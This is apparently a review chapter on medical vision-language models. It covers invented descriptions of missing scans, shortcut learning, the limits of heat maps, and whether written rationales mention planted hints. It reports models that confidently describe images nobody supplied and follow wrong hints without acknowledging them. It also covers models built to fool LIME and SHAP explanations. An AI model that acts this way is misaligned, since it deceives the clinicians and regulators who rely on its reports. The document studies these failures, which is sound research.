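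A model can also guess from how common a disease is among people of the patient's age, sex or race. Vohra (2026), in *Hearsay*, asked three models about a chest X-ray, a brain MRI or a skin mole without attaching an image, and varied the patient's stated age, sex and race. When a 32-year-old Black man asked about his chest X-ray, GPT-5.4 named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in 77 of 100 replies. When the man was white, its most common answer was pneumothorax, in 54 replies.

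Sarcoidosis is more common among Black Americans, and Vohra points out that the experiment cannot show whether the answers came from knowledge of real disease frequencies or from bias in the training text. But real frequencies could not justify these answers, because sarcoidosis is rare in every group and a guess based on frequency alone should usually be that the X-ray is normal.

Ordinary training does little to discourage such guessing. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compare the best possible model that uses images with the best possible model that ignores them. They prove that the difference in average loss is

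I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

where A is the answer, V the image and Q the question. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The difference is therefore the uncertainty about the answer after reading the question, minus the uncertainty that remains after also seeing the image. If the question nearly settles the answer, ignoring the image costs almost nothing.

Suppose a model is learning to answer yes-or-no questions, and it can be 80% sure of the answer from the wording alone and 90% sure if it also uses the image. As in the portable-scanner example, being 80% sure reduces the average loss from 0.69 to 0.50. Using the image as well reduces it to 0.33, so more than half of the possible improvement comes from the text.

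The proof concerns the best possible models, not the ones that training produces. Ahmed and colleagues add the more practical explanation that training sets pair each question with the right image, so a model is never trained on an example where the correct response is to say that the image is missing.

### Descriptions of scans that do not exist

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) call it a "mirage" when a model describes an image that nobody supplied and shows no sign of doubt. They distinguish this from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds false details to a real input. To measure it, they wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them without images.

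The *mirage rate* is the percentage of replies, as judged by GPT-5, that neither mention the missing image nor express uncertainty. It averaged more than 60% across the models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models' rates rose to between 90% and 100%. The mirage rate was lower in the companies' chat interfaces than with direct access to the models, but the difference disappeared when the prompt said that one image was attached.

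The models described the missing images in detail. GPT-5 wrote a radiology report on a nonexistent chest X-ray, with a paragraph of findings and the conclusion that nothing was acutely wrong. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, and both gave the correct textbook features of the tissue they named.

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a chest X-ray, brain MRI, heart tracing, pathology image and photograph of a mole, 200 times each, without supplying any of them. The model named diseases more often than it answered "normal" or declined to diagnose, though both of those were among its most frequent responses. Heart attacks, melanoma and other cancers were common diagnoses. The prompt asked for a "final diagnosis", which may have encouraged the model to name a disease. But a patient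 whose photograph failed to upload could still receive a frightening answer with no indication that the image was missing.

The models in Vohra's experiment declined more often. Sapio (2026) reports in *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* that about 82% of the 11,700 replies gave no diagnosis and 18% invented one. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always declined. Claude Opus 4.7 usually did, but when a 65-year-old white man asked about a "skin mole", it diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 replies. When Vohra changed "mole" to "lesion", it declined all 100 times.

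These replies had separate fields for the diagnosis and the reasoning. In 62 of the 94 melanoma replies, the model noted in the reasoning field that the image was missing but still entered melanoma as the diagnosis. A person reading the reasoning would have seen the problem, but hospital software that copied only the diagnosis would have recorded melanoma.

### Accuracy without the images

A mirage can also contain the right answer. Asadi and colleagues define the *mirage score* as a model's accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them. A model that gets 60% right with images and 45% without has a mirage score of 75%. Across six benchmarks, four leading models had average mirage scores of 70% to 80%. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks towards the top.

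Lucky guesses raise the mirage score. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consisted of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. If a model gets 70% of such questions right with the images, tossing a coin, which gets about half right, would produce a mirage score of 71%. A high mirage score on a yes-or-no test is therefore weak evidence that a model can infer the answers from the text.

On MicroVQA, a test of microscopy questions with about five options each, GPT-5.1 got 44% right without images and 61.5% with them. Random guessing would get about 20% right, so the rest of the 44% must come from the text or from having seen the questions in training. Gemini 3 Pro got 32% right without images and 69% with them, a gain of 37 points. This does not fit the paper's statement that every model scored more without images than it gained from having them, perhaps because the figures come from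 separate runs.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a language model that could not process images. They started with the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, which was far smaller than the leading models, and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large collection of chest X-ray questions. On ReXVQA's private test set, it outscored every leading model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

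The small model scored higher than the radiologists because it had been trained on 100,000 questions written in the same way as the test, and they had not. It had learned which answers usually went with which wording, and on this benchmark that helped more than being able to read an X-ray. The skill would be of no use on a ward, so the result does not mean that a model without images can diagnose patients better than a radiologist.

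Another comparison suggests that asking a model to guess can underestimate how much these clues help it. The researchers gave GPT-5.1 questions without their images, sometimes telling it that the image had been removed and that it should make its best guess. Its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks when they told it this. On a general academic test, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects and better in five.

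Asadi and colleagues propose that a model answering as if an image were present draws on patterns that it does not use when told to guess. They found a related effect with Gemini 3 Pro, whose accuracy without images rose when the prompt named the benchmark. But the guessing instruction also included a request for a written reason and may have made the model more cautious, so the experiment does not establish that the model reasons in two separate ways. It does give benchmark designers a reason to remove the images and test questions both with and without the guessing instruction before deciding that the questions require an image.

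### Stress tests on GPT-5

In 2025, researchers stress-tested GPT-5 and several other models on case questions from two medical journals, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on 1,141 JAMA questions and from 80.9% to 67.6% on 743 NEJM questions. Doctors who reviewed both sets of questions judged that most of the JAMA questions could be answered from the text, so the small drop there does not by itself reflect badly on the model.

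The researchers then hand-picked 175 NEJM questions that required the image to answer. Each had five options, so guessing without the image should have scored about 20%. Without the image, GPT-5 scored 37.7%. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually refused to choose an answer, which was the right response but counted as incorrect.

Changing the answer options showed where much of GPT-5's advantage came from.

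| Version of the 175 questions | GPT-5, text only | GPT-5, image and text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| Options in a different order | 32.0% | 70.9% |
| One wrong option replaced | 33.1% | 69.7% |
| Two wrong options replaced | 29.2% | 73.7% |
| Three wrong options replaced | 24.3% | 86.3% |
| All four wrong options replaced | 20.0% | 90.9% |

With four new wrong options but the same question and correct answer, GPT-5 did no better than random guessing without the image, so the original set of options must have helped it. It may have recognised options it had seen in training, or found some of them easy to rule out. With the image, its accuracy rose to 90.9%, presumably because the image made the new wrong options easier to reject. Changing the options therefore removed the textual clues and also showed that GPT-5 could make good use of the images.

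In another test, the researchers replaced the image with one that supported a previously wrong option. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. It often failed to follow the new evidence, but its accuracy was still well above chance, whereas a model that ignored the images would have kept giving the old answers.

### How an invented finding disguises a guess

Asadi and colleagues found that models guessing from text often described an image that would support the chosen answer, in the same style that they used for real images. These guesses would be easy to recognise if they were labelled as inferences from the wording.

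*Detect Before You Leap* (2026) tested InternVL3-38B by asking where a large hypodense mass, one that looks dark on a CT scan, was coming from. The question already implies that there is a mass. When the image was blank, the model answered that the mass was coming from the pituitary gland. It gave exactly the same sentence when shown a real but unrelated image. Someone who saw only the answer would assume that the model had located a mass on a scan.

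Checking the scan exposes an invented finding only if the finding is absent. A model can guess pneumonia from the wording of a question, then report an opacity because one usually accompanies pneumonia. The scan may well show an opacity, in which case the check won't reveal that the model invented the finding.

The stress tests found related problems when images were present. Researchers who read the models' rationales found correct answers supported by features that were not in the image. In other cases, a model misread the image at the start and its later reasoning reinforced the mistake. These examples don't show how common such failures are. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help, and it lowered most models' accuracy on the NEJM questions.

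A convincing rationale can be weak evidence that a model used the scan. The small text-only model could not receive images, so everything it wrote about an X-ray came from text. Yet Asadi and colleagues report that some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations in the X-ray collection.

### Removing the questions that text can answer

Asadi and colleagues suggest a remedy called B-Clean. Researchers first test all the models they want to compare on the questions without the images. They then delete every question that at least one model answered correctly, and test all the models on the remaining questions with the images. When Asadi and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, only about a quarter of the questions were left.

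| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1, before and after | Gemini 3 Pro, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5%, 15.4% | 68.8%, 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, medical exams | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5%, 41.1% | 77.8%, 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro, academic subjects | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0%, 67.1% | 81.0%, 72.8% |

B-Clean's deletions bias the set of questions that remain, so the lower figures don't reliably measure the models' ability to interpret images. If three models guess at random among five options, at least one will be right on about 49% of questions, and B-Clean will delete all of those. It also removes questions that a model can answer from either the text or the image alone. Many of the remaining questions have wording that suggests a wrong answer, which may be why GPT-5.1 scored below chance on MicroVQA even with the images. Asadi and colleagues recommend the method only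 for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

Ahmed and colleagues used five models to measure how lucky guesses affect the B-Clean rule. The rule flagged 61% of their multiple-choice questions, but random guessing would have flagged 70%. The actual figure could be lower than chance because models sometimes declined to answer or returned nothing. The rule also flagged 17.5% of open-ended questions, which is better evidence that the text gave the answer away because those questions have no options to guess from.

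Wang and colleagues tried to keep more questions by repairing them. They rewrote options, removed arrows and other annotations from images where possible, and kept only questions that seemed to depend on the image. The resulting dataset, also called MedQA-MM, has 1,000 questions. Models scored 5.2% when given the question and options, 28.5% when given the image and options, and 26.6% when given all three.

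A score of 5.2% is far below chance, so the selection has again favoured questions with misleading text. Some of the remaining questions are also faulty. Wang and colleagues classified 70 errors from a development sample and attributed 29 mainly to problems with the question or its data. The set is useful for exposing models that depend on text, but a low score on it does not measure how often a model would misread a patient's scan.

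### Does the model ignore a scan it has been given?

If a model answers correctly without the image, it did not need the image, but we can't infer from this how it answers when the image is there. A doctor might correctly guess the diagnosis from a patient's history and still examine the X-ray before deciding.

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right with images and 60 right without them. At least 20 questions were right with the image and wrong without it, so the image made a difference to those. The scores don't show why the model got the others right, and it may have used the image for all 80. Asadi and colleagues would call the 60% the non-visual component of the model's score, but this doesn't mean that 60 of the 80 correct answers came from the text. They accept this limit and say they do not claim that models never use images.

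The stress tests suggest that GPT-5 did use the images, though inconsistently. Its accuracy on the 175 image-dependent questions was 29 points higher with the images, and it often changed its answer when the researchers substituted a different image. The open models that Wang and colleagues tested gained about 9 points from images on average, and 14 when the images came with only the answer options.

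Changing the image while keeping the question fixed is more informative than removing the image, because the model still has an image to use. Ahmed and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model. According to an automated judge, it answered as though the image supported the question in 74% of cases when the image was blank, 38% when it was a wrong image of the same general kind, and 24% when it came from another field. The model evidently responded to what the image showed. Human reviewers found that the judge overestimated these failures, mainly on wrong images, so the real rates for those are probably lower. A model that confuses one chest X-ray with another is still dangerous, because a mix-up between patients is harder to notice than a blank image.

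Even then, a model's correct answer on the right image may have come from the text. *Mirage Probes* (2026) looks for signs of this in a model's internal activity, which is one of several ways to measure how much a model relies on the image.

### Do the results apply to newer models?

Some of this behaviour changes quickly as newer models replace those tested in *Mirage* and the stress tests. Gemini 3 Pro readily gave diagnoses for missing images in tests by Asadi and colleagues, while Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always declined when Vohra used a nearly identical prompt. The response format may explain part of the difference. Vohra required the models to state whether an image was present and allowed them to leave the diagnosis empty, which made declining easier.

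Ahmed and colleagues ran an exploratory test on five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding the image raised average accuracy by 77 points on questions about scanned documents, but by 36 on VQA-RAD's radiology questions, 13 on ReXVQA's chest X-rays and only 1 on the MedXpertQA-MM exams. The 1-point gain is probably lower than it would be in normal use, because the test limited most of the models to very short answers. In *Mirage*, Gemini 3 Pro had gained about 40 points from the images on the same exams. GPT-5.5 returned no answer to 79% of the questions without images, so its results cover only a small and unrepresentative share of them.

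Companies can train newer models to decline when an image is missing, so one model's mirage rate should not be applied to the next. But the clues in published questions stay the same, and a more capable language model may be better at finding them. A high score on a benchmark of such questions is therefore poor evidence that a model can read scans, unless the researchers also report its score without the images.

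## Can heat maps reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected?

Testing a model without its image exposes shortcuts in the text. Researchers often use heat maps to look for shortcuts in the image. Their appeal is that nobody has to decide in advance what to test. If a model relies on a word printed in the corner of a film, the heat map should highlight that corner, even if nobody suspected it. Heat maps have uncovered a few shortcuts this way, but in controlled experiments they have been much better at confirming a visible shortcut that someone already suspected.

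### How a gradient heat map works

The simplest heat map shows how sensitive a network's score is to each pixel. The software runs the image through the network and picks one score, such as the score for pneumonia. It then works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule from calculus, to find how much that score would change if a given pixel became very slightly brighter. This quantity is the gradient. Training relies on the same kind of calculation to adjust the network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed. The software then drops any minus signs and colours each pixel by the result:

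importance of pixel i = |∂S / ∂xᵢ|,

where S is the score and xᵢ is the brightness of the pixel.

Suppose brightening a corner pixel by 0.01 raises the pneumonia score by 0.03, while the same change to a lung pixel lowers it by 0.005. The gradients are 3 and −0.5. The map shows only their sizes, so the corner pixel appears six times as strongly, and a reader can't see that brightening the lung pixel lowers the score.

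A gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. If the word PORTABLE has already raised the score to its maximum, making the letters slightly brighter has almost no effect and the gradient is close to zero, even though erasing the word would change the answer. Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by starting from a blank image, gradually fading in the real one and adding up the gradients along the way. Expected Gradients, the method in the COVID-19 study, is related. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals as it works back through the network. Grad-CAM, which is common in medical papers, uses the gradients at a late layer, where each value covers a large patch of the image, and enlarges the coarse result to fit the image.

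A concept-activation test, of which TCAV is the best known, measures how a concept that a person chooses, such as "hospital tag", affects a network's output. The person collects images with and without the tag and records the network's internal activity for both. A simple classifier then finds the direction in this activity that separates the two groups. If shifting the activity slightly in that direction raises the score for a disease, the score is sensitive to the tag.

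Another approach ranks training examples by their influence on a prediction. For a given test image, the software estimates how much the network's error would change if engineers gave one training image more weight and retrained the network. If the most influential images for a tagged film nearly all have tags too, the network may be relying on the tag.

### The horse tag and the snow

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a deep neural network with an older kind of model on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. The older model used Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of small image patches. Both models recognised horses well. The researchers made heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a model's output score among the pixels. The network's map highlighted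 the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector model's map highlighted a source tag in the lower left corner of the photograph. Nobody had noticed that about a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector model's decision but barely changed the network's. When the researchers pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

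Because looking through thousands of heat maps takes too long, the team also wrote software, called SpRAy, that groups similar ones together. Using it, they found that the deep network also relied on a shortcut, recognising aeroplanes partly from the padding that software had added at the borders to make photographs square. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had inspected heat maps for all 20 kinds of object without noticing this shortcut.

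In both cases, heat maps revealed a shortcut that nobody had suspected. The shortcuts were visible and lay at the edge of the image, away from the object, so they looked wrong as soon as someone noticed them.

In the other famous example, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) planted the shortcut deliberately. For *Why Should I Trust You?*, they trained a classifier on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to predict "wolf" whenever a photograph had snow or a light background. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, then showed them again with explanations that marked the parts of each photograph that led to the prediction. The number of students who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25.

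The explanations probably helped, but 12 students had thought of snow without them. The model misclassified two of the ten photographs, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow, which was a strong hint. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations.

### Would the tag have lit up anyway?

A heat map may highlight a tag only because the tag is conspicuous. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In one training set, they put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In a second, they put it on half the dogs and half the cats, so it gave no information about the animal. A third set had no watermarks.

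Networks trained on the first set did learn the shortcut, with an AUC of 0.92 when the watermark still predicted the animal and 0.79 when it didn't. But their heat maps barely showed it. On watermarked test photographs, the marked area received about twice the average importance whichever set the network was trained on, even if that set contained no watermarks. Depending on the heat-map method, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3%.

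The team then reversed how the computer stored brightness, so that dark pixels had large values and bright pixels small ones. The pictures were the same, but two of the five methods now gave the marked area less importance with the watermark than without it. *RoentMod* (2025) points to related studies in which heat maps stayed nearly identical after researchers replaced a network's weights with random numbers.

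The methods Clark and colleagues tested included LRP, with the same settings as in the horse study. The tag's conspicuousness doesn't easily explain the horse study's result, since the deep network's map of a tagged photograph highlighted the horse. Cutting and pasting the tag also showed directly that the Fisher vector model used it. Without such an edit, though, a bright tag on a heat map is weak evidence that a model relies on the tag.

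### A test with planted shortcuts

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested all three kinds of explanation on models in which they had planted shortcuts. They used hand X-rays, which doctors read to estimate a child's stage of growth, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of dogs. In each experiment, they marked the training images of one class with a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only on images of children who had not reached puberty.

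To check that a model had learned the shortcut, they calculated a *spurious score*:

spurious score = P( f(x + s) = j | f(x) ≠ j ).

Here x is an image without the planted feature s, f(x) is the model's answer, and j is the class that had the feature in training. The score is the share of images that switch to class j when someone adds the feature, counting only images the model had not already put in that class. If adding the tag to 1,000 such hand X-rays makes the model answer "pre-puberty" for 900, the score is 0.90. The researchers called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for a planted feature and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for every feature and class. They therefore studied models that depended on the shortcut almost completely or hardly at all, while many real models probably fall in between.

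They compared heat maps with a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for random ones. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. They made three comparisons:

- The *known-signal* measure compares the spurious model's map of an image that has the feature with an ideal map that highlights only the feature. A high score is good.
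- The *cause-for-concern* measure compares the spurious and normal models' maps of an image without the feature. A high score is bad, because the spurious model's map then looks normal.
- The *false-alarm* measure compares the two models' maps of an image that has the feature. A high score is bad here too, because the normal model then appears to use the shortcut.

In the hand X-ray results below, the first and third columns of scores cover the plain gradient map, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients.

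| Measure | Tag, three methods | Tag, Guided Backpropagation | Blur, three methods | Blur, Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

All four methods found the tag when the researchers looked for it, but none found the blur. An appendix gives much higher scores for blur, but the paper doesn't define the measure used, so the exact size of the failure is uncertain. The methods also gave false alarms, as maps of normal models partly resembled the ideal map of the tag. This fits Clark and colleagues' later finding about watermarks.

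Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern scores that the maps don't reveal a shortcut when it is unknown. The Guided Backpropagation results clearly support this, since the maps of the two models looked much the same. With the other methods, the maps did differ, as their similarity was weak by the paper's own rule of thumb. But an engineer inspecting a single model has no normal version to compare it with, and a map of an untagged film can't highlight the tag.

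#### The study with 200 people

The researchers also asked 200 people to judge a dog-breed classifier, and warned some of them about possible spurious signals. Participants saw either one of the three kinds of explanation or only the model's predictions, then rated whether they would recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning |
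|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept test (TCAV) | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and the concept test rejected the spurious model. Without a warning, the explanations lowered its median rating from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital might still install a model with that rating.

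Only 51 participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the subject. Experts might do better. The study is also weak evidence of how doctors would judge a model that reads X-rays, because the task was to tell dog breeds apart.

### Why a tag is easier to confirm than a blur is to find

An engineer who suspects the model is using the tag can pick a hand X-ray that has one, make a heat map for the "pre-puberty" score and check the corner where the tag appears. An engineer who doesn't suspect it might inspect only untagged X-rays or make the map for a different age group. She might also see the tag highlighted and ignore it, since tags are normal on X-rays and heat maps often highlight conspicuous objects.

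Blur is hard to spot in a heat map, even for someone who chooses the right film. It has no outline of its own and softens the edges in the background, whereas many heat maps emphasise edges or bright areas. Even a perfect map would highlight the whole background, which a reader could easily mistake for noise.

Concept tests have a similar weakness because somebody has to supply the concepts. When Adebayo and colleagues tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they could not distinguish the spurious models from the normal ones. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes once the researchers tested for them, but it struggled with blur even when they tested for it. Software can suggest concepts by cutting images into segments, but in their trial it separated the tag from the rest of the image in only 25% of cases and did not work for stripes or blur.

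Rankings of training examples revealed a shortcut only if the test image contained it. They could also be falsely reassuring. One common check is whether the most influential training images belong to the same class as the test image, and a model that relied on the tag did better on this check. All the tagged training films were of children before puberty, so matching images by tag also matched them by class.

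### Do heat maps contain information that people miss?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain enough information to detect an unknown shortcut, even if people can't see it. They replaced the human reader with a second classifier. For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 models that used it and 100 that didn't. They trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested how well it could identify which of the remaining 60 models used the shortcut. Its accuracy is the explainer divergence score, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

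The test images were simple computer-generated shapes, with a small square, a stripe or random noise as the shortcut. With heat maps, the classifier's accuracy was 72% to 83% on flat shapes and 99% to 100% on three-dimensional shapes. It did almost as well on three-dimensional shapes that lacked the planted feature and belonged to a class unrelated to the shortcut, although people could see nothing suspicious in those maps. Training examples and concepts also gave better results than guessing, though concepts were usually the least informative.

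Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the earlier measures. In their version of the known-signal test, a heat map of pure noise scored 0.965 and a perfect one scored 1.000, a gap so small that it would make the measure almost worthless. Adebayo and colleagues, however, had found that two random images score close to zero. The two teams probably scaled or compared the maps differently, so the criticism may not apply to the original figures.

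The reply shows that a shortcut can change a model's heat maps in ways that people don't notice. It doesn't show how to find an unsuspected shortcut, because the second classifier had learned from dozens of models with exactly that shortcut. To use this method in a hospital, engineers would first have to think of the shortcut and plant it in models of their own.

### Invisible shortcuts in medical images

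A later paper, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, applies a similar idea to real scans. It compares three networks by combining each one's Grad-CAM heat maps across a whole test set. The first is the model under suspicion, the second learns the same diagnosis from balanced data, in which a trait such as sex is unrelated to disease, and the third learns to identify the trait itself. For each network, the method divides the maps into regions and ranks the regions by importance. If the suspect model uses the trait, its ranking should resemble the trait network's more closely than the balanced network's ranking can explain.

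In one experiment, the researchers trained a model to detect fluid around the lungs on X-rays of 4,975 women who had it and 4,975 men who didn't, but only 25 X-rays of women without it and 25 of men with it. After they accounted for the balanced network, the correlation between the suspect model's ranking and the sex network's was 0.90 to 0.92 for one network design and 0.76 to 0.80 for another. For a model that diagnosed Alzheimer's disease from brain MRI scans, the correlation was 0.89. The correlation fell towards zero as the researchers made the X-ray training data more balanced.

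This is good evidence that pooled heat maps can confirm a shortcut that people can't see in an image. But the researchers had to name sex as the suspected shortcut and know each patient's sex. The method also assumes that each region shows roughly the same body part in every image. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) notes that shortcuts often change position from image to image, which makes them harder to detect.

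Clustering doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular shortcut first, but its record on medical images is mixed. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) planted a brightness change in chest X-rays and a timestamp in images of the digestive tract. One analysis of the X-ray model grouped the altered X-rays into a clear cluster, but another missed them. In the timestamp test, none of the typical patterns that the software extracted focused mainly on the timestamp. Even when clustering works, someone still has to work out what the images in a cluster have in common.

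### A map shows where, not what

*From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) argues that a Grad-CAM heat map, which researchers often call an explanation, is only a measurement. A person still has to propose what the model is responding to at the highlighted spot and then test that idea.

Suppose a model detects a collapsed lung by finding the chest drain. The drain often lies over the lung, so the heat map highlights the lung, and a radiologist may conclude that the model has recognised the disease. A heat map, particularly a coarse one such as Grad-CAM, would look much the same in either case. Distinguishing the two explanations requires removing the drain from the image or testing the model on patients who don't have one.

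Checks of heat maps can miss shortcuts that overlap with the anatomy. Clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps of correct answers from the chest X-ray classifier *PulmoX-Net*. They judged that 93% focused at least partly on the lungs or chest, and they saw attention to visible artefacts in 9%. The 9% may be too low if some of the maps that looked right were highlighting a drain or a wire over the lung, or too high if some highlighted conspicuous artefacts that the model didn't use.

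### How well do heat maps locate disease?

Heat maps are also imprecise about location. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven methods on ten findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding as a reference, and three others also outlined it to show how closely experts agree. The researchers measured overlap, which is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. They also measured the hit rate, which is how often the map's brightest point fell inside the reference outline.

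Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but averaged over the ten findings, it did 26.6% worse than the radiologists on overlap and 29.4% worse on hit rate. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared several times on the same film. For lung lesions, the overlap was 76.2% worse. Grad-CAM did beat the radiologists on overlap for two findings, including consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

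The results for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, matter most for finding shortcuts. The model was meant to detect these devices and did so very well, with an AUC of 0.969, yet the brightest point of its heat map fell on the device only 36% of the time. If a model used a drain as a shortcut, its heat map could easily miss the drain in the same way.

Heat maps can match radiologists' outlines much better in other tasks. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, Grad-CAM maps for 912 images had an average overlap of 0.72 with radiologists' outlines and a hit rate of 0.91. Tumours in CT images are often compact and easier to separate from their surroundings than findings on a chest X-ray, which may account for some of the difference.

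These figures don't directly measure whether a heat map is faithful. A faithful map of the portable-scanner model would highlight the corner of the film and score zero for locating pneumonia. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that poor localisation could come from either the model or the heat-map method. Good localisation is ambiguous too, because the map may highlight the right place for the wrong reason.

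### Explanations built to mislead

A dishonest developer can also make a model's explanations look innocent. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, attacked two popular methods that explain a prediction by repeatedly altering the input and recording how the output changes. The altered inputs often look unlike real data, so a model can learn to recognise them. Slack and colleagues built models that made biased decisions about real cases but switched to a harmless rule when they detected an altered input, so the explanations described the harmless rule. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this attack. Ordinary training does not reward such a disguise, so the problem mainly concerns buyers and regulators who rely on explanations from a company that wants its model approved.

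## Does a written rationale mention the cue that changed the answer?

A heat map highlights a spot but leaves people to work out what the model responded to there. A written rationale could name the shortcut. To test whether rationales do this, researchers need to know what changed the model's answer, so they add a *cue*, a hint or mark that points to one of the answer options, and check whether the rationale mentions it.

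### How the planted-cue experiment works

The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, record its answer, and then repeat the question with a cue that points to a different option, such as the line "Hint: the correct answer is B". If the answer changes to B, the cue is the likely reason, because nothing else in the question changed. The researchers keep these cases and count how many rationales explicitly mention the cue, which they call *acknowledgment*. Choosing the cued option without mentioning the cue is *silent cue following*.

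Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly on its own. When researchers add hints to wrong options, it switches to the hinted option on 60 questions, and 15 of those 60 rationales mention the hint. The acknowledgment rate is 15 out of 60, or 25%, and the rate of silent cue following is 45 out of 100, or 45%. In general,

silent cue following = F × (1 − A),

where F is the share of all answers that follow the cue and A is the share of those answers whose rationales mention it.

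Silent cue following can therefore fall for two reasons. If the model follows only 20 hints and mentions 5 of them, the rate drops to 15%. The rate also drops to 15% if the model still follows 60 hints but mentions 45, though in that case it gets as many questions wrong as before.

### Where the experiment comes from

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added biasing features to prompts, such as a suggested answer or worked examples in which the correct option always came first. These features changed the models' answers on hard reasoning tasks, but the written reasoning rarely mentioned them.

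In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the method to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. They used six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion and answers hidden in the question's metadata. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Rationales that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

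Young repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1 and 11 other models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 academic questions. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 40% to 90% across models and also depended on the hint. Models mentioned a professor's suggestion in 54% of the cases where they followed it, but mentioned their own supposed earlier answer in only 36%.

### Wrong hints on medical exam questions

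In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) applied the method to medicine. They gave three commercial models 100 questions from MedQA, which are written in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Each question came in three versions: without a hint, with a hint to the correct answer, and with a hint to a wrong one. The models had to explain their reasoning in two to four sentences and then choose an option.

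| Model | Correct, no hint | Correct, wrong hint | Followed the wrong hint | Followed it silently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 74% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 85% |

Claude mentioned the wrong hint in 51 of its 100 rationales, while the other two models almost never did. But Claude followed the hint about 80% of the time whether or not its rationale mentioned it (41 of 51 when it did, 39 of 49 when it didn't).

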